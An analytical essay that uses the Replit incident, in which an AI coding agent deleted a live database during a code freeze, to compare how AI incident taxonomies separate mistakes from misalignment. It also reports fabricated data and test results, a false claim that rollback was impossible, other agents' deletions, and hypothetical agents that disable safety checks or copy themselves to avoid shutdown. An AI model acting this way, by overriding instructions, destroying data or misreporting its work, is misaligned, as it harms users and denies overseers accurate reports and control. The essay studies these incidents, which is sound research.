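The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses. He was trying "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent's models. Lemkin was delighted at first. By July 17, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had run up more than $600 in extra charges and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

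But the next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test, which is an automatic check on one part of a program. He later described a set of 4,000 records about people who did not exist. He had also declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission, and he said the agent kept ignoring it.

Then Lemkin found the live database empty. It had held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Hackaday's *Vibe coding goes wrong as AI wipes entire database* (2025) reproduces a message in which the agent reported that the database "appears empty" and suggested something had cleared it since his last login. When Lemkin pressed it, the agent said it had deleted the data itself. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), it named the command it had run, "npm run db:push",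 and quoted a written directive it had broken: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database, so Replit's rollback feature could not restore it. This was false, as Lemkin reported that the rollback worked. Fortune credits him with recovering the data, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes a Fast Company article that credits Replit. Either way, the data was recovered, so Hackaday was wrong to report that Replit had no rollback feature.

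Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded on July 20. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem, but it did change its product:

- **Separate databases.** Replit apps had used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to a company announcement that PulseAugur quotes. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described a test version of the new arrangement, which gives each app two. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can now read most live databases but cannot modify them.
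- **Access to documentation.** On August 1, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could consult the company's full product documentation.
- **Plan Mode.** Customers can discuss a project with the agent in a mode that does not change any code.

If the agent deletes a table from the development database, that deletion can still reach the live database when the customer publishes the app. Replit now flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer's approval. In *Replit’s new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, SaaStr welcomes Plan Mode but doubts that it enforces a code freeze.

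### Whose word each claim rests on

Replit has confirmed some of this story, but other parts rest on Lemkin's posts or on text that the agent generated.

| Claim | Best available source |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the live database | Masad |
| Development and live data shared one database | Replit's announcement |
| The agent lacked the relevant internal documentation | Masad |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin; Masad acknowledged the complaint |
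| The agent invented records and test results | Lemkin |
| The agent ran "db:push" and broke a written directive | The agent's messages, in Lemkin's screenshots |
| The agent "panicked" when queries returned nothing | The agent's messages only |

The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. This makes even the most repeated detail, that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, hard to interpret. In The Register's article, the remark follows his description of the fictional people, so the warnings may have been about fake data. SaaStr connects them to the code freeze. If they were about the freeze, the agent had much clearer notice of it than a single line in a file would have given.

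The agent's account of its own reasons is much weaker evidence. When asked why it did something, a language model generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which may not describe the process that led to the action. Lemkin's prompts also strongly encouraged a confession. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and the agent's reply repeated much of that wording. Lemkin had it rate the disaster out of 100, and it chose 95. Goedecke recounts in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin also had it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff.

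Parts of the agent's confession are doubtful. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been using Replit for about nine days. It also wrote that it panicked because its queries came back empty and then ran the command. If the database was already empty, the command did not empty it. The queries may have failed for some other reason, or the agent may have made up the sequence afterwards. Masad's statement establishes that the agent deleted the data, but not when or why.

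Server logs could show when the command ran and what the database held at that moment. The command and the directive are reasonable working assumptions because Replit could check them. Logs would not show whether the agent panicked, so a classification should give almost no weight to its stated motive.

### Labels others have given the incident

The AI Incident Database entry has the machine-assigned MIT labels "lack of capability or robustness", "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". Its title refers to "Unauthorized Destructive Commands", which suggests a different problem, since an agent can be capable of following an instruction and still not follow it. The entry also has only one set of labels for the deletion, the fabricated results and the false claim about rollback.

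The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is a "hazard". Like the EU's definition of a serious incident, these definitions do not depend on anyone's intent.

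OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* classifies the deletion as an incident, with harm to property and business operations. The AI-generated rationale gives the agent's "malfunction and misuse" as the cause but doesn't explain "misuse". In most taxonomies, misuse requires a person who intends harm, and nobody here did, although the word might refer loosely to letting an agent work on live data. The rationale also relies on "permanent data loss", which did not occur. The event probably still qualifies as an incident because it disrupted Lemkin's work, but someone who counted only lasting damage could call it a hazard.

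OWASP chose a harsher label, using the "Replit meltdown" as its example of rogue agents when it announced its list of risks for agents. It associated that category with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". "Misalignment" fairly describes an agent that disregards an instruction. Whether "concealment" applies depends on how one interprets the agent's false statements. "Self-directed action" seems too strong, because all of the agent's known actions took place while it was building Lemkin's app.

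Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) cite Replit in *Scheming in the wild* as an example of real-world misalignment. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and call behavior "scheming-related" if it is only covert or only misaligned, or if it may be a precursor to scheming. By that definition, breaking the freeze was scheming-related even if the agent hid nothing. Their count of 698 scheming-related incidents begins in October 2025, too late to include Replit. They worry that a willingness to disregard instructions could develop into strategic scheming, which could lead to loss of control, but they found no catastrophic case. Mylius also built the tool that labels incidents by the MIT scheme, which classified the same event as "lack of capability" rather than "misalignment".

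METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. The cases come from METR's own tests, documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and private reports by companies, so the Replit deletion is not among them. The deletion would also be hard to score, because the scores depend on what the agent knew when it ran the command, and no one outside Replit can say.

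*What AI governance and policy can learn*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes the deletion as a breakdown between the person, the model and the workspace, which includes the agent's permissions and the software around it, rather than as an agent "going rogue". This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call an organizational risk.

### Was the deletion misalignment or a mistake?

In Google DeepMind's scheme, the classification depends on the fact that Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze. If the agent had that instruction and ran the command anyway, it deleted the database because of how it weighed instructions against its task. Shah and colleagues would call that reason intrinsic. Masad made clear that the designers did not endorse it, so the deletion looks like misalignment rather than a mistake.

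Behavior D falls under misalignment by the same reasoning, but the agent in D switches off a working safety check. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and he concluded that Replit offered no way to enforce it. Replit's agent had no mechanism to disable, so its behavior is weaker evidence of a tendency to get around safeguards.

The classification becomes less clear if the agent did not know what its command would do. The command "db:push" normally updates a database's structure to match a program's code but can delete data in the process, so the agent may have expected a harmless update. It may also have believed that it was working on a development copy, since even Lemkin's team had not realized that there was only one database. In either case, the agent would have knowingly broken the freeze but unknowingly destroyed the data. As with behavior D, the test of intrinsic reasons would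 still favor misalignment if disregard for the freeze explains why the agent ran the command.

The answer would reverse if the freeze was missing from the text that the model received just before it issued the command. The agent would then have lacked information that Lemkin had given it earlier, so the cause would be extrinsic and the deletion a mistake. This could have happened because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and software for long sessions often shortens or summarizes the earlier parts. Lemkin's team had worked with the agent for more than 100 hours.

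The agent later quoted the directive from a project file called replit.md. It matters whether the software supplied that file to the model before the command or only afterwards, when Lemkin demanded an explanation, and Replit's records may show which.

### Fake data, an empty database and the rollback claim

The agent could have deleted the data for one reason and made false statements for quite another, so they need separate classifications.

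According to The Register, Lemkin was already complaining about fabricated data and test results before he reported the deletion. The OECD monitor's summary reverses that order, describing the fabrication as an attempt to "cover up the error". If the fake data came first, it cannot have been meant to hide the deletion. It may have made a broken program appear to work, which resembles proxy gaming. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests could learn to produce whatever output passed, and Shah and colleagues would classify that as misalignment. However, programmers also create sample records for ordinary testing. If the agent did so without understanding that Lemkin wanted only real records, the fake data was a mistake.

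The message that the database "appears empty" was true, but it was misleading if the agent knew that it had emptied the database. SaaStr describes an attempt to conceal the deletion, which is possible. But if the earlier command was no longer in the agent's context, the agent would have found an empty database with no apparent cause and had little else to report.

The false claim about rollback is more plausibly a mistake. Masad said that the agent had lacked the proper internal documentation, and Replit responded by supplying it. The Stack notes that a public quick-start guide explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. The guide might have helped Lemkin, but not an agent that did not consult it. Fortune reports that Lemkin considered whether the agent had made up its answer or had not known about the available options.

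Missing documentation does not explain why the agent was so specific. It could have said that it did not know whether a rollback would work, but it told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database. If a probe of the model's internal activity showed that it was guessing, the reason for its confidence would be intrinsic. The claim would then count as misalignment, as an invented court precedent (A) does when training has rewarded a chatbot for sounding convincing.

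Scheming is a less likely explanation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define strategic deception as misleading someone with untrue information to achieve a misaligned goal. The agent had no obvious goal that it could have advanced by telling its customer the damage was worse than it was. If it had wanted to hide the deletion, it would have had a good reason to restore the data quietly.

### Results under the other schemes

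The remaining schemes mostly agree that the incident was small. They disagree about whether to blame the agent, the product or neither.

| Scheme | The deletion | The rollback claim | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TASRA* | Outside the taxonomy | Outside the taxonomy | Similar failures that harm a whole society |
| Center for AI Safety | Organizational risk | Organizational risk | Evidence that training had given the agent a flawed objective |
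| International AI Safety Report | Reliability | Reliability, as a hallucination | An agent that people could no longer stop |
| MIT repository | Lack of capability, or own goals | False or misleading information | Whether the coder treats the broken freeze or the lost data as the risk |
| Seoul statement | Resembles evasion of oversight, but not severe | Not covered | A pattern of evading oversight in high-stakes work |
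| EU AI Act | Probably not a serious incident | Not a separate incident | Lasting and serious damage to property |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not covered | Not covered | Mass casualties or losses above $1 billion, from one of the listed acts |
| IMDA | Unauthorized action | No exact match | Proof that Lemkin had permitted the command |
| Microsoft | Excessive agency or prioritization | Hallucination | The agent's reason for running the command |

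The organizational heading fits the deletion well even if the agent was also misaligned. A single database held both test and live data, the agent could change all of it, and the freeze depended on the agent obeying it. Lemkin said at the time that Replit had been promising improvements "soon", so the company may have known about some of the weaknesses. In *TASRA*, that knowledge could move a much larger disaster from "worse than expected" to "willful indifference". An investigator would first have to decide whether the creator was Replit, which built the agent, or Anthropic, which built the models.

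The EU result is hypothetical, because the reporting duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025. Under the definition alone, losing records that were restored within days is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. If the rollback had failed, the value of the records would have mattered. The Stack calls "production" a rather grand word for a quickly built pet project, which suggests the loss would have been modest.

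The incident would also fall far below the thresholds in the company frameworks. Whether Anthropic's term "recklessness" or "persistence" fits better depends on what task the agent was trying to complete and whether it had reason to expect damage. The messages Lemkin published do not show either.

One can again assign IMDA's label from the instruction and the log alone, but choosing among Microsoft's categories requires knowing why the deletion happened. It counts as excessive agency if the main problem was that the agent had too much access, prioritization if the agent put its task ahead of Lemkin's data, and misinterpretation if it believed the freeze did not apply to this kind of command.

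### Later deletions by other agents

Days later, another coding agent destroyed a user's files, and the cause was easier to identify. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* reports that Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at Cyware, was experimenting with Google's Gemini CLI, a tool that takes instructions through a text window. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes how the agent misinterpreted one failed command, hallucinated a series of file operations and permanently deleted Gupta's work, then produced a message admitting to "gross incompetence".

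The Gemini CLI data loss would ordinarily be a mistake in Google DeepMind's scheme. The agent was wrong about where the files were, and the published accounts mention no instruction against moving them. It would be closer to misalignment if the agent had noticed the failure and continued anyway. IMDA would classify it as an "erroneous action" rather than an "unauthorized action". OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) attributes the loss to a malfunction and, unlike the entry on Replit, does not mention misuse.

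Gupta fared worse than Lemkin, even though his agent's failure was probably a mistake and Lemkin's was probably misalignment. Gupta lost files permanently, while a rollback could reverse the damage in Lemkin's case. This difference came from the available backups, not from the type of failure.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, lifeof_jer reported a similar case from 2026, in which the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's live database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. As with Replit, the list shows that the agent could state the rules afterwards, but the case for misalignment depends on whether it was aware of them when it deleted the data.

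## Where the taxonomies disagree and what follows

Labels for the Replit deletion ranged from "lack of capability" to "rogue agents", and the taxonomies disagree similarly about the five test behaviors. The table shows the heading in each taxonomy that best fits each behavior. The OpenAI row covers only its Tracked Categories.

| Scheme | A: invented precedent | B: overloaded line | C: destructive compound | D: disabled safety check | E: copy to avoid shutdown |
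|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TASRA* | None | None if local; Type 3 if national | Type 2 or 3 | None for the lost file; Type 3 or 4 for the payment system | None until harm follows |
| Center for AI Safety | Organizational risk | Organizational risk | Organizational risk | Organizational risk or rogue AI | Rogue AI |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability | Loss of control |
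| Google DeepMind | Mistake or misalignment | Mistake | Mistake | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| MIT repository | False or misleading information | Lack of capability | Lack of capability | Own goals or lack of capability | Own goals |
| Seoul statement | None | None | None | Evasion of oversight | Evasion of oversight |
| OpenAI thresholds | None | None | None | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | None, unless it is a weapon | Unclear | Evading control, if the harm is large enough |
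| IMDA | None | Erroneous action | Erroneous action | Unauthorized action | Unauthorized action |

### Words, headings and gaps

Some of the disagreement is about words. *The AI risk repository* uses a term from psychology, "jingle jangle fallacies", for cases where different risks share a name or one risk has several names. Its example is "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government watching its citizens.

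The sources also use "misalignment" in different ways. Shah and colleagues apply it to a lending model that had a bias it could not describe. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count a single action against a user's intentions or a company's policy as misalignment. OpenAI calls a system that can stop an agent's conversation "misalignment monitoring", but warns that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions.

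The meaning of "systemic risk" also varies. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* follows the EU in using it for large-scale threats to society, and notes that in finance it usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures. OpenAI uses the EU's term in its governance framework but defines it to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which is close to California's wording for catastrophic risk.

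Definitions of "loss of control" vary most. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, counts any case with clear evidence of scheming or related behavior, according to Eastern Eye. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, puts the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at Level 2 on its own loss-of-control scale. A reader who sees the term in a headline can't tell which meaning the writer intends.

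Behavior D appears in the table under ten different headings. Agreeing on terms would not settle where it belongs, because the schemes classify behavior by different facts, such as what the developer expected, what the agent knew or what it had permission to do. Some of these facts are harder to establish than others. Anthropic called its models' break-ins operational failures in July and misalignment in September. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that the explanation for the break-ins changed, while the finding about which models had acted did not. It therefore rates evidence about who acted separately from evidence about why. For the Anthropic break-ins, it reports high confidence in who acted and medium confidence in the cause. For a case in which an OpenAI model shared files publicly during training, it reports low confidence in the cause. A classification based on causes is more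 likely to change after an investigation than one based on actions.

The empty cells for B and C also follow a pattern. Both behaviors fit in every research taxonomy if the harm is large enough, but not in the Seoul statement, OpenAI's thresholds or SB 53, which single out certain dangers and do not try to sort every harm. Even a research taxonomy can lack a heading for accidents, though. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks* has 13 categories, including one called "control" that combines misalignment, loss of control and rogue AI. A blackout caused by a missing maintenance record would have to be classified by its effects, perhaps those on the economy.

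Taxonomies normally have gaps. The frameworks in *The AI risk repository* cover an average of 8 of its 24 subdomains, ranging from 1 to 20. Accidents are not the most neglected subject, since more than half of the frameworks include lack of capability and only 7% include risks from interactions between AI systems.

### Incident counts

The clearest practical effect is on statistics. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored posts about AI behavior from 0 to 9 and counted an incident as "scheming-related" if it scored at least 5. The total depends heavily on that cutoff:

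| Minimum score | Incidents, October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |

The score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behavior, so the cutoff depends on the evidence as well as on definition. Still, a journalist could honestly report any of these figures as the number of serious cases. In the only incident to score 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a software project volunteer who had rejected its code.

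The researchers told the AI model that did the scoring to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, so that their count would exclude mistakes. They concede that some of the worst harms in the count may still be mistakes. In one case, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's drive, including years of photographs. In another, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a computing environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Either agent might have misread its instructions or failed to foresee the result.

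Shaffer Shane and colleagues also expect ordinary error to become a less believable explanation as models improve. If they are right, a deletion that counts as an error this year might count as scheming-related in two years, and the number of scheming-related incidents would rise even if agents behaved the same way. Their expectation is plausible but unproven. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold during their study, and they list more capable models, wider use and changes in reporting among the possible reasons.

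The unit of counting matters as much as the definition. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records the whole surge as one entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Few if any of the Observatory's incidents would count as loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' strict definition.

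The AI Incident Database has at most eight incidents of an AI system pursuing its own goals under its MIT labels, compared with the 698 scheming-related cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X. Much of this difference comes from coverage, because the database relies mainly on news reports and held only a small fraction of those cases. The Replit deletion is better evidence of the effect of definitions, since it counts as a lack of capability under the MIT labels but would be scheming-related under Shaffer Shane and colleagues' definition.

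A third collection can be used to measure how much one doubtful label matters. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 published cases of agents failing, being attacked or proving vulnerable. They judged that the agent itself had acted in 380 of them, and that 33% of those 380 had caused real harm. But 113 records were debatable, for instance because a person might have taken the decisive step. Settling all of these one way would lower the share that caused real harm to 27%, and settling them the other way would raise it to 42%.

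The share of incidents in a category can also change while the category's definition stays the same. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* once put 38% of incidents in the top two risk levels of the EU's AI Act. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now puts 31% there. The database may have grown between the two versions, so relabeling may explain only part of the change.

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud rose and tools for generating images, voices and video came to account for around half of all reports. Failures of capability or robustness could still have become more frequent, because these figures are shares rather than counts.

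### Remedies

Suppose behavior D has brought down a payment system. An engineer who calls this a mistake will probably ask for a more capable model and more testing before deployment. One who calls it misalignment will want to change what training rewards and supervise the agent more closely. Someone who calls it an organizational accident will order an audit and ask why the bank relied on a typed instruction to protect a national service, and whether its staff felt able to object. Each of these measures could help, but a company with a limited budget has to decide which to take first.

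Anthropic's break-ins are the best evidence that headings and remedies go together, since each of the two headings suggested a different remedy. However, Anthropic changed the heading because it had learned more about the models, and that new evidence may also have led to the new remedy. If so, the heading itself made little difference.

Replit's response also suggests that a company can act without deciding whether an agent was mistaken or misaligned, since separating the test database from the live one was sensible in either case. The heading a failure is placed under can suggest too narrow a set of remedies. Google DeepMind's definition would classify the agents' failures in Zhou and colleagues' office tasks as misalignment, yet adding one sentence to the user's instruction prevented most of the harm without any retraining.

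A wrong heading may sometimes lead a company to the wrong fix, but neither the Anthropic case nor the Replit case proves it. A stronger test would be to give several safety teams the same incident under different headings and compare the fixes they propose.

### Forecasts and research attention

Forecasts of AI catastrophe could go wrong in the same way. If a questionnaire asks experts to divide the probability of a catastrophe between misuse and loss of control, an expert who expects a disaster like B must either leave it out, which makes the total too low, or add it to loss of control, which makes that figure too high. This effect is also unproven, but researchers could measure it by giving a random half of the experts a third option for accidents.

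Besides its list for agents, OWASP publishes a list of the top risks for applications built on language models, which gives some evidence of how experts rank unintended harm when they have a heading for it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares the experts' ranking with one based on recorded incidents. Misinformation, the closest heading to behavior A, ranked thirteenth among the experts but second in the incidents. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incidents.

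Overall agreement between the rankings was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The experts were not necessarily wrong, since they may have been thinking about how bad an attack could be rather than how often people report one. But a security team that followed only the experts' ranking would spend little time on a kind of failure that appears often in the records.

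Tests of agents can have a similar bias. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in the InjecAgent benchmark involve an attacker. Their own registry of 487 records includes 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. Among the 81 cases in which a generative AI agent acted and did real harm, 34 (42%) had no attacker. By contrast, only five of the registry's 285 security disclosures and research demonstrations involved real harm.

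These figures describe what people chose to publish, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using them to estimate how common failures are or to set priorities for benchmarks. They also don't measure how much research money or time goes to accidents. They do show that an agent could pass every test in a widely cited benchmark without anyone having checked how it behaves when no one is attacking it.

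### How well raters agree

Incident counts are only useful if different people would apply the labels in the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between two raters, *P*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost every item, if one category is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 2 of 100 tasks as violations but never flag the same task. They agree on 96 tasks, so *P*<sub>o</sub> is 0.96. Since both nearly always answer "no violation", chance alone would produce agreement of 0.98² + 0.02², or 0.9608. Kappa is then about −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

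*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had this problem. It used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether agents had overstepped their limits and compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for improper reading of files and close to zero for two other categories, largely because they had very few violations. The kappa of 0.37 for whether an agent had followed its instructions matters more, because behavior D depends on that judgment.

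Human raters often agree more closely, though on small samples. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports an average agreement of 0.71 among three of its authors, who labeled five security incidents with their own taxonomy. In the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, two experts scored 52 posts with an agreement of 0.70, and the best AI model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This study comes closest to testing the boundary between errors and misalignment, since its raters had to consider whether an ordinary explanation was more plausible than scheming. But they gave a single score for the strength of the evidence and did not have to choose between "mistake" and "misalignment" as Google DeepMind defines them.

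*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used a larger sample of 150 incidents involving children, which two coders labeled independently. Their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. This fits the idea that causes are harder to label than effects. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot, however, the experts agreed least about severity, which concerns effects.

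The MIT pilot also suggests that unclear definitions cause some of the disagreement. With the original instructions, four of the eight AI models did worse than chance at assigning the EU's risk levels. After the researchers added five clarifications, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the experts' agreement with each other on all five of the pilot's classification schemes. That result is somewhat inflated, because the researchers wrote the clarifications after studying errors on the same ten incidents.

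### Plural schemes and borrowed categories

Arguably, the taxonomies were never supposed to agree. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) defends having several, because a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms answer different questions. The AI Incident Database hosts more than one for this reason, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. The paper makes an exception for legal definitions, which determine what a company must report. Conflicts between jurisdictions therefore create friction, and someone must eventually reconcile them.

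This is a good defense of schemes that people use for their original purpose. A bank that sorts by permission and a laboratory that sorts by motive don't need to agree. Problems arise when one document borrows another's categories but omits part of them.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, combines the EU's risk levels with MIT's labels for cause and domain. It improves on MIT's scheme by allowing several domain labels per incident. But it allows only two values each for entity, intent and timing, and drops the option "other". The MIT coders needed that option for the intent of 30% of their risks and the entity of about a fifth. A coder using *RiskNet* on the fatal Uber crash would have to name either the software or the engineers as the cause. *RiskNet* also lists 25 subdomains, while the MIT repository lists 24 and the AI Incident Database's page on the scheme lists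 23, so comparisons between them need care even when the labels look the same.

Borrowing can also make a scheme more complete. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act repeats the Bletchley Declaration's pair of misuse and control almost word for word. It also adds most of the Hiroshima code's list, including tool use, physical systems and chain reactions, and mentions major accidents separately. B does not fit the Bletchley pair, but it fits several of these additions. California's legislators did the reverse. They mentioned "malfunctions" in their findings but defined only the kind in which a model evades control.

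Having several taxonomies is therefore harmless in itself, but copying a heading without its definition, subheadings or option for unclear cases is risky.

### Proposals for a common vocabulary

The most modest proposal is to translate between schemes. *The AI risk repository* is meant as a shared reference to which other frameworks can be matched. Kumar and colleagues built a similar "crosswalk" from their registry to OWASP's ten risks for agents, with written rules for each. They assigned at least one category to all 451 records within OWASP's scope, but 350 needed more than one. Such a crosswalk is useful for finding similar cases but is a poor basis for ranking risks, because one event can add to several totals.

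*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) goes further by proposing vocabularies that computers can read. It notes that most AI risk taxonomies exist only in research papers. If every database linked its terms to a published definition, software could detect that two trackers mean different things by "misalignment", but it could not determine which meaning fits a particular agent.

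Clearer definitions might help settle disputes about classification. Under a policy on the AI Incident Database's staging website, taxonomies should have definitions clear enough to do this. The improvement in the MIT pilot suggests that this is realistic for some labels. It may not be realistic for Google DeepMind's boundary between mistakes and misalignment, because even with a perfectly clear definition, an outsider would still have to guess what the model knew.

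Developers may end up setting the standard themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define when and how it shares misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Wheatley (2026) reported later that month in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that the company had published a framework and six more incidents. More disclosure is welcome, but a standard organized around misalignment could easily miss B, where nothing was wrong with the agent's goals. *Deviant Machines* notes that OpenAI has also cautioned that its reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs, so other researchers should not treat them as a rate.

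Wisakanto and colleagues put less weight on categories. In their method, assessors trace the steps by which an AI system could cause harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands. They would weigh a blackout by its expected damage, whether people called it a mistake or an organizational failure. But assessors still have to think of the path first, and their estimates for rare disasters rest largely on judgment.

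None of these proposals can make up for missing facts. Kumar and colleagues found no public information about whether safeguards had worked in 390 of their 487 records, and the registry lists the agent's access to tools as unknown in every record. Without such details, nobody can reliably distinguish an unauthorized action from an erroneous one. Sidhu and colleagues propose a common reporting template and recommend that companies preserve records of what users asked, what the agent did and how its permissions changed. Those records would help coders apply almost any of the taxonomies, but keeping them means storing more of users' private data.
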